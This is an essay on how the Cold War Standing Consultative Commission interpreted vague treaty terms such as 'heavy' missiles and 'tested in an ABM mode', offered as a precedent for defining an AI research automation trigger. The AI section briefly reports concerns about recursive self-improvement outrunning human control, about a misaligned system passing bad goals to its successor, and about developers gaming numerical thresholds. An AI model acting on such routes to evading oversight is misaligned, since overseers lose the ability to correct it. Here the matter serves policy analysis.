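# Joint consultative commissions as interpreters of vague arms control terms, and whether one could define an AI research automation trigger

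## Vague treaty terms, the commissions that interpret them, and AI triggers

Countries often sign arms control treaties without agreeing on what some of the terms mean. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised, in Article II of their *Interim Agreement* (1972) on strategic offensive arms, not to convert launchers for "light" intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for "heavy" ones. The agreement did not define a heavy missile. On the day it was signed, the American delegation recorded its regret that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition, and said it would consider an ICBM heavy if it had "a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then operational on either side. The Soviet delegation made clear that it did not accept this, according to a State Department report printed with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations'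 *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Both governments were therefore bound by a term they interpreted differently, and within three years a new Soviet missile had led to an open dispute over it.

The two countries took that disagreement, and many later ones, to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a standing joint body of their own officials. The 1991 START treaty had a similar body, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and the 2010 New START treaty had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commissions' record is relevant now because some people want governments to accept obligations that begin once AI systems automate AI research, a condition at least as hard to define as "heavy".

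### The agreements of 1972

The *Interim Agreement* came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from November 1969 to May 1972. It froze offensive missile forces for five years. Neither side could start building new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and a protocol capped missile launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The freeze was meant to hold until the two sides could negotiate a fuller agreement. They signed that agreement, SALT II, in 1979, limiting each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. The United States never ratified it, but both governments said they would respect its limits, and the United States did so until 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

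The other agreement signed that day was the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty. It limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that each side would otherwise build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could have two defence sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The parties also promised not to give other missiles and radars, such as those built against aircraft, the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty had no end date, but the United States left it in June 2002, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

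Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side checked on the other with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which the texts call national technical means of verification. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Relying on remote sensors shaped what the negotiators chose to limit, since a satellite can photograph a silo but can't easily count missiles in a shed. Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner on the SCC, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that around 1966 the United States had moved its attention from missiles to launchers because its sensors could monitor launchers more readily.

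### Why negotiators leave terms vague

Often negotiators cannot agree on a definition. The Soviet delegation held throughout the talks that the deal on heavy missiles did not need one, so the Americans accepted a clause with the term undefined rather than have no clause at all. On mobile land-based launchers, they instead went without a clause. They dropped their proposal for an explicit ban so that the agreement could be concluded, and stated for the record that they would regard deployment as inconsistent with its objectives.

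Treaty terms are also hard to define for technology that does not yet exist. The ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose, as a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and then listed what such a system was "currently consisting of", namely interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A list of 1972 hardware alone would have gone out of date with the first new kind of weapon. The word "currently" avoided that, but it left unclear how the treaty's limits applied to devices that nobody had built.

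Precision also has a drawback, since a precise line shows each party exactly how far it may go. If the delegations had fixed a maximum volume for a light missile, designers could have built right up to it. The ban on "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" benefits from being broad, because a list of forbidden nets and sheds would have seemed to permit everything else. But somebody has to decide whether a particular cover breaks the rule, and each side later complained about covers that the other had put over missile silos.

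### Ways to settle the meaning afterwards

The American declaration about heavy missiles is a *unilateral statement*, one party's announcement of how it interprets a provision. A party can use such a statement to warn the other party and perhaps to reassure its own parliament, but the statement does not bind anyone else. This one was also less clear than it looked, because it defined "heavy" using the phrase "significantly greater" without specifying how much greater.

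Both sides can instead agree on a reading, as they did on the same day, in the same agreement, about the size of missile silos. An *agreed statement*, a text that the heads of both delegations initialled, provided that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of silos. Ambassador Smith, for the United States, then stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and Minister Semenov replied that the Soviet understanding was the same. This kind of exchange, called a *common understanding*, gave "significantly" an *operational definition*, meaning one that specifies what to measure. But the definition gives a range where one figure would have been clearer, and it does not settle whether a silo could grow in depth and width at once. If every dimension grew by 15 percent, the volume would grow by about 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52).

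The most demanding method is to amend the treaty. Under Articles XIV and XVI of the ABM Treaty, both countries must ratify an amendment before it takes effect, as they did the treaty itself. In the United States, ratification requires the advice and consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block an amendment when all 100 are present.

Two sets of documents that the two governments signed on 3 July 1974 show how much depends on the method. The first was a protocol that cut the permitted ABM sites from two to one. It changed what the treaty allowed, and it had to be ratified before it took effect. The second was a set of detailed procedures, prepared by the SCC, for dismantling surplus weapons. These took effect at once, and the Senate committee received copies on 23 August. The procedures did not need ratification because the ratified treaty already called for them.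 Article VIII required the parties to destroy surplus systems "under agreed procedures", and Article XIII gave the SCC the job of agreeing on them.

*Interpretation* here means settling what an existing term requires, and *amendment* means changing what the treaty requires. Governments that agree on a volume for "heavy" are clearly interpreting the treaty. If they agree that "one site" means two sites, they are clearly amending it, even if they call the change an interpretation. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and governments have a motive to call a change an interpretation because that lets them avoid a vote they might lose.

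### What a consultative commission is

A consultative commission is a standing body of the treaty parties' representatives that meets regularly and decides only by agreement. In the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), each government had a commissioner, a deputy, two executive secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty assigned the commission questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a party could raise a matter without accusing anyone of a violation. The commission could also consider proposed amendments but could not bring them into force. Its proceedings were private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, described its work to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations as continuous, open-ended negotiation on how to implement the agreements.

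Unlike a court, the SCC had no neutral judges whose ruling would bind the losing side, so a party that was not persuaded could keep its own reading indefinitely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the commission also could not impose sanctions. A government that could not resolve a dispute there could accept the disagreement, raise it at a higher political level or, as a last resort, leave the treaty with six months' notice.

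The SCC also had no inspectors and no other means of collecting evidence. Each side presented what its own sensors had picked up, usually disguised enough to protect the source, and the other side explained as much as it chose to. Article XIII provided for information "on a voluntary basis". This could work because both delegations arrived with independent knowledge of what they were arguing about.

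### AI research automation as a condition

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They define automation as using AI to carry out parts of this sequence, and stress that it comes in degrees, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do all the work. The far end of the scale, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, is often called recursive self-improvement.

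The leading companies are well along this scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still set the overall direction and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

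The case for tying obligations to this process rests on a feedback loop. Better AI systems do better AI research, which yields better systems, and the people in charge may lose the ability to follow or correct the process. Pistillo and colleagues worry more specifically that a system with bad goals could be assigned to train and test the next one and pass those goals on. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the effort to be international because, they argue, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to develop AI, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the loop had been starting across the industry since about that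 summer and "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

A *trigger*, a condition that brings obligations into force, fits this situation fairly well. Governments that would refuse to restrain their companies today might accept restraints that start only when the danger is closer, provided that their rivals' restraints start too. But some people doubt that AI will soon be able to improve itself. When Anthropic raised the prospect of a coordinated slowdown in June 2026, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who described the big companies as jumping on a "hype train". Automation inside Anthropic has advanced considerably since then. How much it speeds up progress is less certain, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow self-improvement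 even if AI systems did all the thinking.

A numerical trigger would be hard to set because the available measures disagree. If the threshold were half of all code, Anthropic had crossed it by May 2026, when Claude's share passed 80 percent. If it were half of all research projects led by AI, the company was only about halfway to that threshold in August. Output figures are also hard to use. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research staff polled in March put their own gain at about four times. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and advise using them in combination, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. They also expect tasks to change as people move towards checking the work of machines,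 so a percentage of today's tasks may mean little in three years. A developer that wanted to stay under a numerical threshold could probably do so, for instance by having people approve work that they had not really directed.

Drafters therefore tend to fall back on a *qualitative trigger*, one stated in words that need judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, proposes speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, and "full" is an adjective much like "heavy". An invented clause, which comes from no treaty or bill, can stand for the whole family. Under it, obligations begin

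> when AI systems carry out most AI research at any developer without material human direction.

Almost every word in this trigger would need interpreting. "Most" could refer to code, experiments, computing time or decisions. "Material human direction" is even harder to interpret. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. One government could call that material direction, while another could say that the agents had done the research and the people had merely commissioned it.

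The parties would also know less about each other than the SCC's delegations did. Satellites can't show whether a person or an AI system chose an experiment. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, and substantial automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it.

Suppose two rival governments had ratified the invented clause and set up a consultative commission to interpret it. To give the clause a working meaning and update that meaning as the technology changed without renegotiating the treaty, the two delegations would have to agree on what to measure and find a way to measure it. Both governments would also have to accept the result as an interpretation of the clause rather than an amendment to it.

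## The first commission and its first disputes, 1972 to 1979

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set out seven tasks for the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). Within it, the two governments would:

- consider questions about compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- voluntarily provide information that either thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider unintended interference with satellites and other national technical means;
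- consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for dismantling ABM systems where the treaty required it;
- consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

The negotiators used the word "agree" only for dismantling, and on everything else the parties promised to talk or to inform each other. The phrase about ambiguous situations became useful in 1973, when American analysts found new Soviet silos and could not tell what they were for.

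A memorandum of 21 December 1972 formally created the commission and included a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war in its remit. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and also whenever either commissioner asked. On 30 May 1973 the commissioners signed nine short regulations, under which they would take turns presiding, give each other notice of topics when they could, and write to each other between sessions. They could record their results in English and Russian if they thought it necessary.

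Paragraph 8 of the regulations, which kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them, was disputed from the start. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) records talks held three days before the memorandum was signed, in which the Soviet side offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans gave way on how to title and label the draft. An American official suggested, half joking, that they sign the memorandum and use the regulations as informal guidelines. The Soviet side considered the two documents closely connected, and the regulations took another five months.

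### Rules for dismantling missiles

The commission's first substantial task was to write rules for dismantling and replacing launchers. Under the Interim Agreement and its protocol, the Soviet Union could exceed 740 submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. The agreement did not specify when a new submarine began to count, how long the Soviet Union then had to dismantle the older launchers, or how much of an old silo it had to destroy.

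The procedures attached to the minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) settled all three points, mostly with criteria that a satellite could observe. A new submarine counted from the day it first moved under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. Its owner then had four months to finish dismantling the land-based launchers it replaced, or six months if it replaced an older submarine. At a silo, crews had to dismantle or destroy the doors, door rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks, remove the parts, and leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. At an above-ground site, they had to make the launch pad unusable across at least 20 metres.

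Under the general test behind these details, reactivating an old launcher should not take substantially less time than building a new one, and the other side's sensors should be able to detect the attempt.

Neither delegation had much freedom in these talks. The session opened on 2 April 1974, but the National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) are dated 18 April, and staff complained in the meantime that the wait was embarrassing. The instructions set priorities for Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner, and specified which points he could drop and on which he should seek new orders if the Soviet side had not moved after several weeks. The delay was partly due to disagreement among U.S. agencies. Defense Department staff wanted the Soviet Union to also destroy the underground control bunkers at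 its oldest silos. The council's staff objected that this would be costly for the Soviets and would not lengthen the time they needed to reactivate a site, and the final instructions did not include the demand.

The Soviet commissioner, General Ustinov, depended on Moscow in the same way. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June, his deputy telephoned Graybeal to say that word had arrived from Moscow. The two sides settled the last paragraph before midnight and initialled the final texts in the early hours, in time for a summit. Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko signed them in Moscow on 3 July. Graybeal later told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the United States had obtained about 80 percent of what it first asked for. He said it had asked for strict rules at a time when only the Soviet Union was dismantling anything.

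The commission could also amend the procedures "as it deems appropriate". Acting on their governments' instructions, the two delegations could therefore change a binding rule without going back to either legislature. They later wrote a protocol in 1976 on replacing ABM equipment and another on sending urgent notifications under the 1971 agreement.

### How a question reached Geneva

Compliance questions began with intelligence analysts, who compared data from American sensors with the text of the agreements. If something looked doubtful, a group from the interested agencies reviewed the evidence and sent recommendations to the president. The president, not the commissioner, decided whether to raise it. Once the delegation had raised a subject, it also needed instructions for each position it took.

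Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the choice of which issues to raise was, and probably should be, ad hoc. He said common sense ruled out issues that would expose intelligence sources, were trivial, or had no link to the terms of an agreement. Graybeal compared the choice to chess, because a complaint about Soviet conduct could draw attention to similar American conduct. He also thought delay was dangerous, because an unanswered question would undermine confidence in the agreement.

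In practice the United States was slow to raise compliance questions in the SCC. It first did so at a special session, which *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short official history, dates to 28 January to 13 February 1975. Its four questions were about the new silos, the size of a new missile, concealment, and an air-defence radar called the SA-5 that might have been tracking ballistic missiles.

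By then the questions were also a domestic problem. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, warned President Ford that Senator Henry Jackson was holding hearings to find evidence of Soviet violations, which he would use against the next arms agreement. Kissinger himself believed the Soviets had violated nothing. He argued that the ambiguities arose because treaty language could not cover every activity in advance, and that more detailed rules would only lead each side to work around them.

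By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six, according to a State Department report printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The near balance was deliberate. Buchheim said Soviet officials made sure that American conduct took up about half of the time spent on compliance. Compliance took up only a small fraction of the commission's time, and implementation took up most of the rest.

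### Doubts that information removed

The new silos, which American analysts called III-X, would have broken the freeze in the *Interim Agreement* if they were missile launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical review, put their number at about 150. Soviet officials replied that the silos were hardened control centres for launching missiles in other silos, and that American satellites could confirm this.

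Communication lines running to the silos suggested that they were control centres. But their doors opened quickly, which a control centre does not obviously need, and the Soviets had not destroyed the old centres. At the special session, the United States said it would be satisfied if the Soviets destroyed the old centres and redesigned the doors. The Soviet delegation repeated its earlier explanation.

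The minutes of Kissinger's briefing to Ford show that American officials mostly believed the Soviet explanation. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and a lot of electronics, which would be a very expensive disguise. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, was more worried about the future. Converting one of these silos to hold a missile would take about six months, and nobody could prove that the Soviets would never do it.

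The United States closed the matter in early 1977, about four years after it first noticed the silos and two years after the special session. It did so after further talks and a review of the intelligence, on the basis that the silos were in use as control centres. The commission gave analysts a Soviet explanation to test, but the proof came mainly from watching the sites. The Heritage Foundation objected that the government's account did not address the old control centres, which the Americans had asked the Soviets to destroy.

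American explanations settled several Soviet questions in a similar way. The Soviets asked about a large radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, which they suspected was an illegal ABM radar. The Americans explained that it tracked objects in space, gave early warning and helped with verification. In 1978 the Soviets asked whether new early-warning radars in Massachusetts and California could support a nationwide missile defence. The United States supplied technical information, and the Soviets took note of it. The Americans answered a question about an abandoned ABM site in Montana with photographs taken before and after it was dismantled.

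The Soviets also asked about 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966 but had not destroyed to the standard of the 1974 procedures. The Americans reported what had become of each one, including those they had sold. Graybeal thought that the Soviets already knew and wanted to match American complaints with their own. Buchheim was a little more sympathetic to the Soviets. He said that Americans found it reasonable to leave some of these launchers substantially intact "because we are the good guys".

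### Practices that changed without an admission

Graybeal considered shelters over American missile silos the only real and legitimate Soviet concern. The 1972 ban on deliberate concealment did not require changes in existing construction practices. From 1962 to 1972, the United States had covered its Minuteman silos with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather during construction. In 1973 it began to use prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

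The Soviet Union argued that the shelters were deliberate concealment and had to be removed. The United States replied that they protected the work from bad weather and that it did not intend to hide anything. Both could be right about the facts, because a shelter that keeps out snow also blocks a satellite's view. Kissinger privately admitted he was uneasy about the shelters and said that "all hell would break loose" if the Soviets did the same. Brown suggested taking off the roofs in daylight and good weather, which would cost about $750,000.

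In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters over silos that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets complained that the smaller shelters still impeded verification. They raised the issue again in the SALT II negotiations in November 1978. It had become more important because they needed to distinguish silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the parties included a ban on shelters that impede verification in a common understanding attached to SALT II. The United States maintained throughout that it had complied.

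Soviet concealment followed a similar course. During 1974 American analysts saw nets and canvas over equipment at missile test sites, covers over submarine hull sections, and sheds over railway lines at a missile factory. They also found a rubber dummy submarine, which they identified by a bend in it. At the special session the United States asked the Soviets to stop the concealment at several named sites. The Soviets answered that the *Interim Agreement* did not cover test ranges, and in at least one case said they could not find the activity. Soon afterwards American analysts concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding.

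In a similar case in 1977, the Soviets put a large net over a silo undergoing conversion at a test range. They denied that the agreement applied, but then removed the net. The SA-5 radar activity also stopped after the United States complained.

In these cases each government could satisfy the other without admitting wrongdoing. But the governments did not always settle what the disputed terms meant. The Soviets removed the net, for example, but the parties still disagreed about whether the concealment rule applied at test ranges.

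### A missed deadline

The 1974 procedures led to their own compliance problem. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had 51 replaced launchers to dismantle, and it had missed the four-month deadline for 41 of them. The United States decided to raise this, but the Soviets admitted it first, blaming technical difficulties and promising to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official, thought the admission had been difficult for the Soviets and must have needed approval from the highest leadership.

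The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions. The columnist Jack Anderson, writing in the Washington Post in September 1979, alleged that the Soviets had finished in October 1976 and had lied about it in June. Part of the disagreement may be over what "finished" means, since the State Department conceded minor discrepancies at several sites. It held that none of the launchers could fire a missile or quickly return to service.

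When the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations heard testimony on the episode, Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether a failure to meet the procedures wasn't at least a technical breach of the treaty, if the procedures clarified and defined what the treaty required. Raymond McCrory of the CIA replied that the deadline came from the SCC, not the treaty itself, and left the legal question to lawyers.

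Graybeal said that the procedures were legally binding on both countries, like any other international agreement, and that the Soviets had broken them, the only Soviet violation he knew of. But the procedures added no new obligation "in terms of limits", so the executive branch had sent them to the relevant committees for information and had not asked the Senate for its consent. He did not think the Soviets had had too many usable launchers, which would have broken the *Interim Agreement* itself.

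In his answer, Graybeal distinguished the numerical limits, which the commission could not change, from the rules for applying them, which it could write and which bound both sides. Muskie still had a good point, because the Soviet Union had promised to dismantle older launchers under agreed procedures, and failing to follow those procedures arguably broke that promise. The four-month deadline was also a real constraint that had not existed before July 1974. The Senate did not object, perhaps because the new constraint fell almost entirely on the Soviet Union.

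The Soviets dismantled several surplus ABM launchers at a test range in 1972. After July 1974 they reported that the work had followed the new procedures, although American analysts knew that some of it had not. The launchers had no military value, but the United States complained about the inaccurate report so that the Soviets would take more care with the next one.

### The Kamchatka test range

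The delegations filled one gap in the treaty by agreement. Article IV of the ABM Treaty exempted equipment used for development or testing from the limits on deployment, provided it was within "current or additionally agreed test ranges", but the treaty did not name the current ranges. Just before the 1972 negotiations ended, the Americans had given the Soviets a list of the ranges they knew of on both sides. The Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it, saying that national technical means were enough to prevent misunderstanding.

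In October 1975 the Soviets installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where their long-range test missiles landed. Kamchatka was not on the American list. If it was not a current range, the Soviets had created a new one without the agreement that Article IV required. But an older ABM radar was already there when the parties signed the treaty, which suggested that Kamchatka might have been a test range all along.

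The United States did not think the radar mattered strategically, but it wanted an accurate record. The Soviet delegation said a range with radar instruments had existed on Kamchatka in May 1972, and offered to treat it as a current test range. The Americans continued the exchange until they got a fuller answer. By July 1979 the Soviets had acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were their only ABM test ranges, and the parties had agreed in the SCC on how to establish new ones.

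This is the best example from the 1970s of the commission interpreting a vague term. The delegations decided what "current" covered and closed the list without amending the treaty. Agreement was easier because little was at stake and, under the Soviet reading, the radar could stay where it was.

### The missile the commission could not define

The dispute over "heavy" missiles was much harder. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973 and began to put it into silos that had held the SS-11, its main light missile. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-11 had a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 about 100, an increase of roughly 45 percent. The SS-19 was surely heavy by the standard the United States had set out in a unilateral statement in 1972, and by that standard the Interim Agreement would have barred it from those silos. But the Soviets had rejected the statement.

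When the United States raised the matter in early 1975, the Soviet delegation argued that the agreed limit of 10 to 15 percent on the growth of silos was enough to keep light missiles from becoming heavy ones. But the SS-19 fitted within that limit, because Soviet engineers had made better use of the space inside the silo and in some cases had dug it about 15 percent deeper.

Kissinger told Ford that the Soviets were acting legally. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, remarked on the irony that the United States would break its own unilateral statement if it built such a missile, while the Soviets would not, because they had never accepted the statement. The Americans were themselves planning a missile in the same class as the SS-19, the MX, and Kissinger noted that American silos had even more unused space.

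The officials therefore had little hope of winning the argument. They raised it to show that they cared about the distinction and to prepare for a better definition in the next treaty. They also doubted that volume was the right measure. William Clements, Schlesinger's deputy, observed that designers were fitting more and more into small spaces, which would make volume a poor guide to capability. Fred Iklé, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to use throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of warheads and associated equipment that a missile can deliver. The SS-19 had a throw-weight of 7,000 pounds, almost four times the SS-11's 1,800. Kissinger said that the Soviets would never accept that measure.

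They did accept it, but in SALT II rather than in the SCC. The SCC dropped the subject because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating a dividing line between light and heavy missiles, and Graybeal thought that a government working on the same issue in two places was "likely to buy the same horse twice". SALT II, signed in June 1979, defined the line by launch-weight and throw-weight, with the SS-19 as the upper limit for light missiles. Senator Charles Percy complained that the United States had in effect adopted the Soviet definition.

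The definition still had a gap. The Americans said they would use a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms for their new light missile, but the Soviets did not say whether those figures described the SS-19. Senator John Glenn feared a repeat of 1972, and Graybeal warned the senators not to treat the Soviets' silence as agreement.

The SCC probably could not have set limits on launch-weight and throw-weight, as the SALT II negotiators did. The Soviets were already deploying the SS-19 and would have gained nothing by agreeing to call it heavy, whereas in negotiating a whole treaty each side had other things to trade. Such limits are also hard to describe as an interpretation of an agreement that mentioned neither launch-weight nor throw-weight.

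SALT II did leave one definition to the SCC, which would agree on criteria for which future aircraft counted as "heavy bombers". Graybeal said the criteria were already causing difficulty inside the American government, which had not yet raised them with the Soviets. He wanted the American commissioner kept informed of treaty negotiations, so that delegates would not "solve" a problem by leaving it to the SCC.

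### What privacy helped and what it cost

Both American commissioners thought the privacy rule had made the SCC more effective. A delegation could admit a delay or ask an awkward question without newspapers concluding that the agreements were failing. Buchheim told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in a confidential setting. He said the word "cheating" came up in the SCC, but the Soviets did not take it well in public. The handling of the 41 launchers supports his view, since the Soviet leadership would probably not have volunteered that admission at an open meeting.

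Graybeal said that the negotiators of paragraph 8 had made clear that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto over a decision by the American government to publish. The United States released a paper on compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the next month. They had complained earlier about American press articles that speculated about violations just before the 1975 special session.

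Six congressional committees received a record of any understandings the SCC reached, but not minutes of the meetings where American officials decided what to raise. The committees therefore could not easily tell whether the administration was ignoring a problem. Glenn suspected that a president who had spent months promoting a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that a treaty's supporters had the most to lose from unresolved doubts.

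Muskie was more concerned about the public. People heard specific accusations and then a general assurance that the SCC had resolved everything, and he thought they would believe the accusations. The SCC's privacy made it difficult to answer them properly. Even the 1974 procedures were still secret in 1979, at the Soviets' request, so outsiders could not judge whether a discrepancy at a dismantled silo was minor.

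### Cheating or ambiguity

Melvin Laird, who had been defence secretary when the agreements were signed, made the best-known accusation. In a Reader's Digest article that Percy quoted to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Laird called it incontrovertible that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal answered that Laird had stretched the facts. He said he knew of no violation of either 1972 agreement and considered the SCC an effective place to raise and resolve questions. Buchheim wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the American concern.

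Both men had run the American side of the commission, and the administration that Buchheim served was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. Even so, their view of Soviet compliance is more credible than Laird's, because officials had told Ford the same thing in a secret meeting four years earlier. Those officials also wanted to protect an arms agreement, but they had access to the intelligence and did not need to reassure the public in that meeting.

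But Buchheim's claim about every case was too broad. The Soviets did not stop deploying the SS-19, and no new information resolved the concern about its size. In this case, the Heritage Foundation had a reasonable complaint that arguing over legal details could distract from what the Soviets were doing with the freedom that vague terms gave them. In 1972 Laird had told Jackson in writing that the Soviets could enlarge their light missiles by only about 30 percent in volume. The SS-19 went well past that, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to the figure.

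## Defining "tested in an ABM mode", 1972 to 1985

The commission did better with another phrase that the negotiators had left undefined. Article VI of the ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", and the delegations in Geneva agreed in writing on how to apply the ban, first in 1978 and again in 1985, without amending the treaty. This is the commission's closest precedent for defining an AI research automation clause, because the phrase covers activity that can look the same from outside whether its purpose is innocent or forbidden.

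### What Article VI left open

Defences against aircraft and missiles work in much the same way. A radar finds and tracks the target, and an interceptor missile flies out to meet it. Warheads from long-range missiles are smaller and much faster than aircraft, so an anti-aircraft system cannot normally hit them. But a country could try to improve such a system step by step until it could. If it succeeded across its whole air-defence network, the treaty's limit of 100 ABM launchers at a site would do little to restrict its missile defences.

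Article VI therefore banned both giving other equipment this capability and testing that equipment in an ABM mode. The testing ban looked easier to check, since tests take place in the open at known ranges, while a system's capability depends on what is inside it.

The phrase also appeared in Article II, which counted a radar or missile as part of an ABM system if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". If the Soviet Union, for example, tested one air-defence radar in an ABM mode, every radar of that type would count as an ABM radar, and nearly all of them would be in places where the treaty allowed none.

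On 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the American delegation explained how it would read "tested in an ABM mode". It would consider a radar so tested if, for example, the radar took measurements of a test target re-entering the atmosphere, or took measurements during a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same test range. It exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation (recording how the weapon performed).

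Six days later the Soviet delegation confirmed that it shared the American understanding of a different term, "mobile" ABM systems. It gave no such confirmation for "ABM mode", so the American reading remained a unilateral statement, like the one about heavy missiles.

### The SA-5 radar

During 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, was tracking ballistic missiles descending towards the ABM test range at Sary Shagan. Under the American reading, this was a test in an ABM mode unless the radar was only serving the range.

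The State Department's account, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, gave several possible explanations for the tracking. The Soviets might have wanted precise measurements of the missiles' flight, which would be ordinary instrumentation. They might have been upgrading the SA-5, or collecting data for a new ABM system or one that could shoot down both aircraft and missiles.

The department did not think the SA-5 was close to becoming an ABM system. The Soviets would first have needed to run many more tests of a significantly different kind and make extensive changes to other parts of the system. American sensors could have observed those changes, and by July 1979 the Soviets had made none.

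Even so, Graybeal ranked the SA-5 first among the eight American compliance questions in importance to US security, ahead of the new silos and the SS-19. He admitted that the United States had delayed raising it, for what he considered good reasons, and said a government should be sure of its facts before it complained. He also cited the case as evidence that the delegations could discuss a sensitive subject without exposing intelligence sources.

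When the Americans raised the issue in early 1975, the Soviet delegation denied that the Soviet Union had tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. It added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, the exemption the Americans had announced in 1972.

Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets had mentioned the American statement in their defence, and that it "may have hurt us". Buchheim, who handled the issue later, remembered the Soviets as more careful, describing the radar's use in terms that clearly fitted the American statement without mentioning it. In both accounts, the Soviet Union used the statement as an excuse even though it was not bound by it.

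The Soviets stopped the activity soon after the complaint. This gave the United States what it wanted for the moment, but the Soviet government had conceded nothing about the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode". It could have switched the radar on again the next year and given the same answer.

### The definition of 1978

The delegations discussed the treaty's unclear provisions in the 1977 and 1978 sessions. On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners initialled an Agreed Statement about parts of Articles II, IV and VI and about the use of air-defence radars at test ranges.

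The American government later described the central definition publicly. A radar was "tested in an ABM mode" if it performed certain functions, such as tracking and guiding an ABM interceptor. It also qualified if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor at the time, but tracking a missile was not enough by itself.

The Americans had therefore given up part of their 1972 reading, under which measuring a re-entering target could count as testing. In exchange, they got a definition that both sides accepted and that was easier to apply. An interceptor launch is conspicuous, so an analyst could start by checking whether one had been in flight when the suspicious radar was operating. The definition also left some room for unforeseen cases, since it gave the forbidden functions only as examples.

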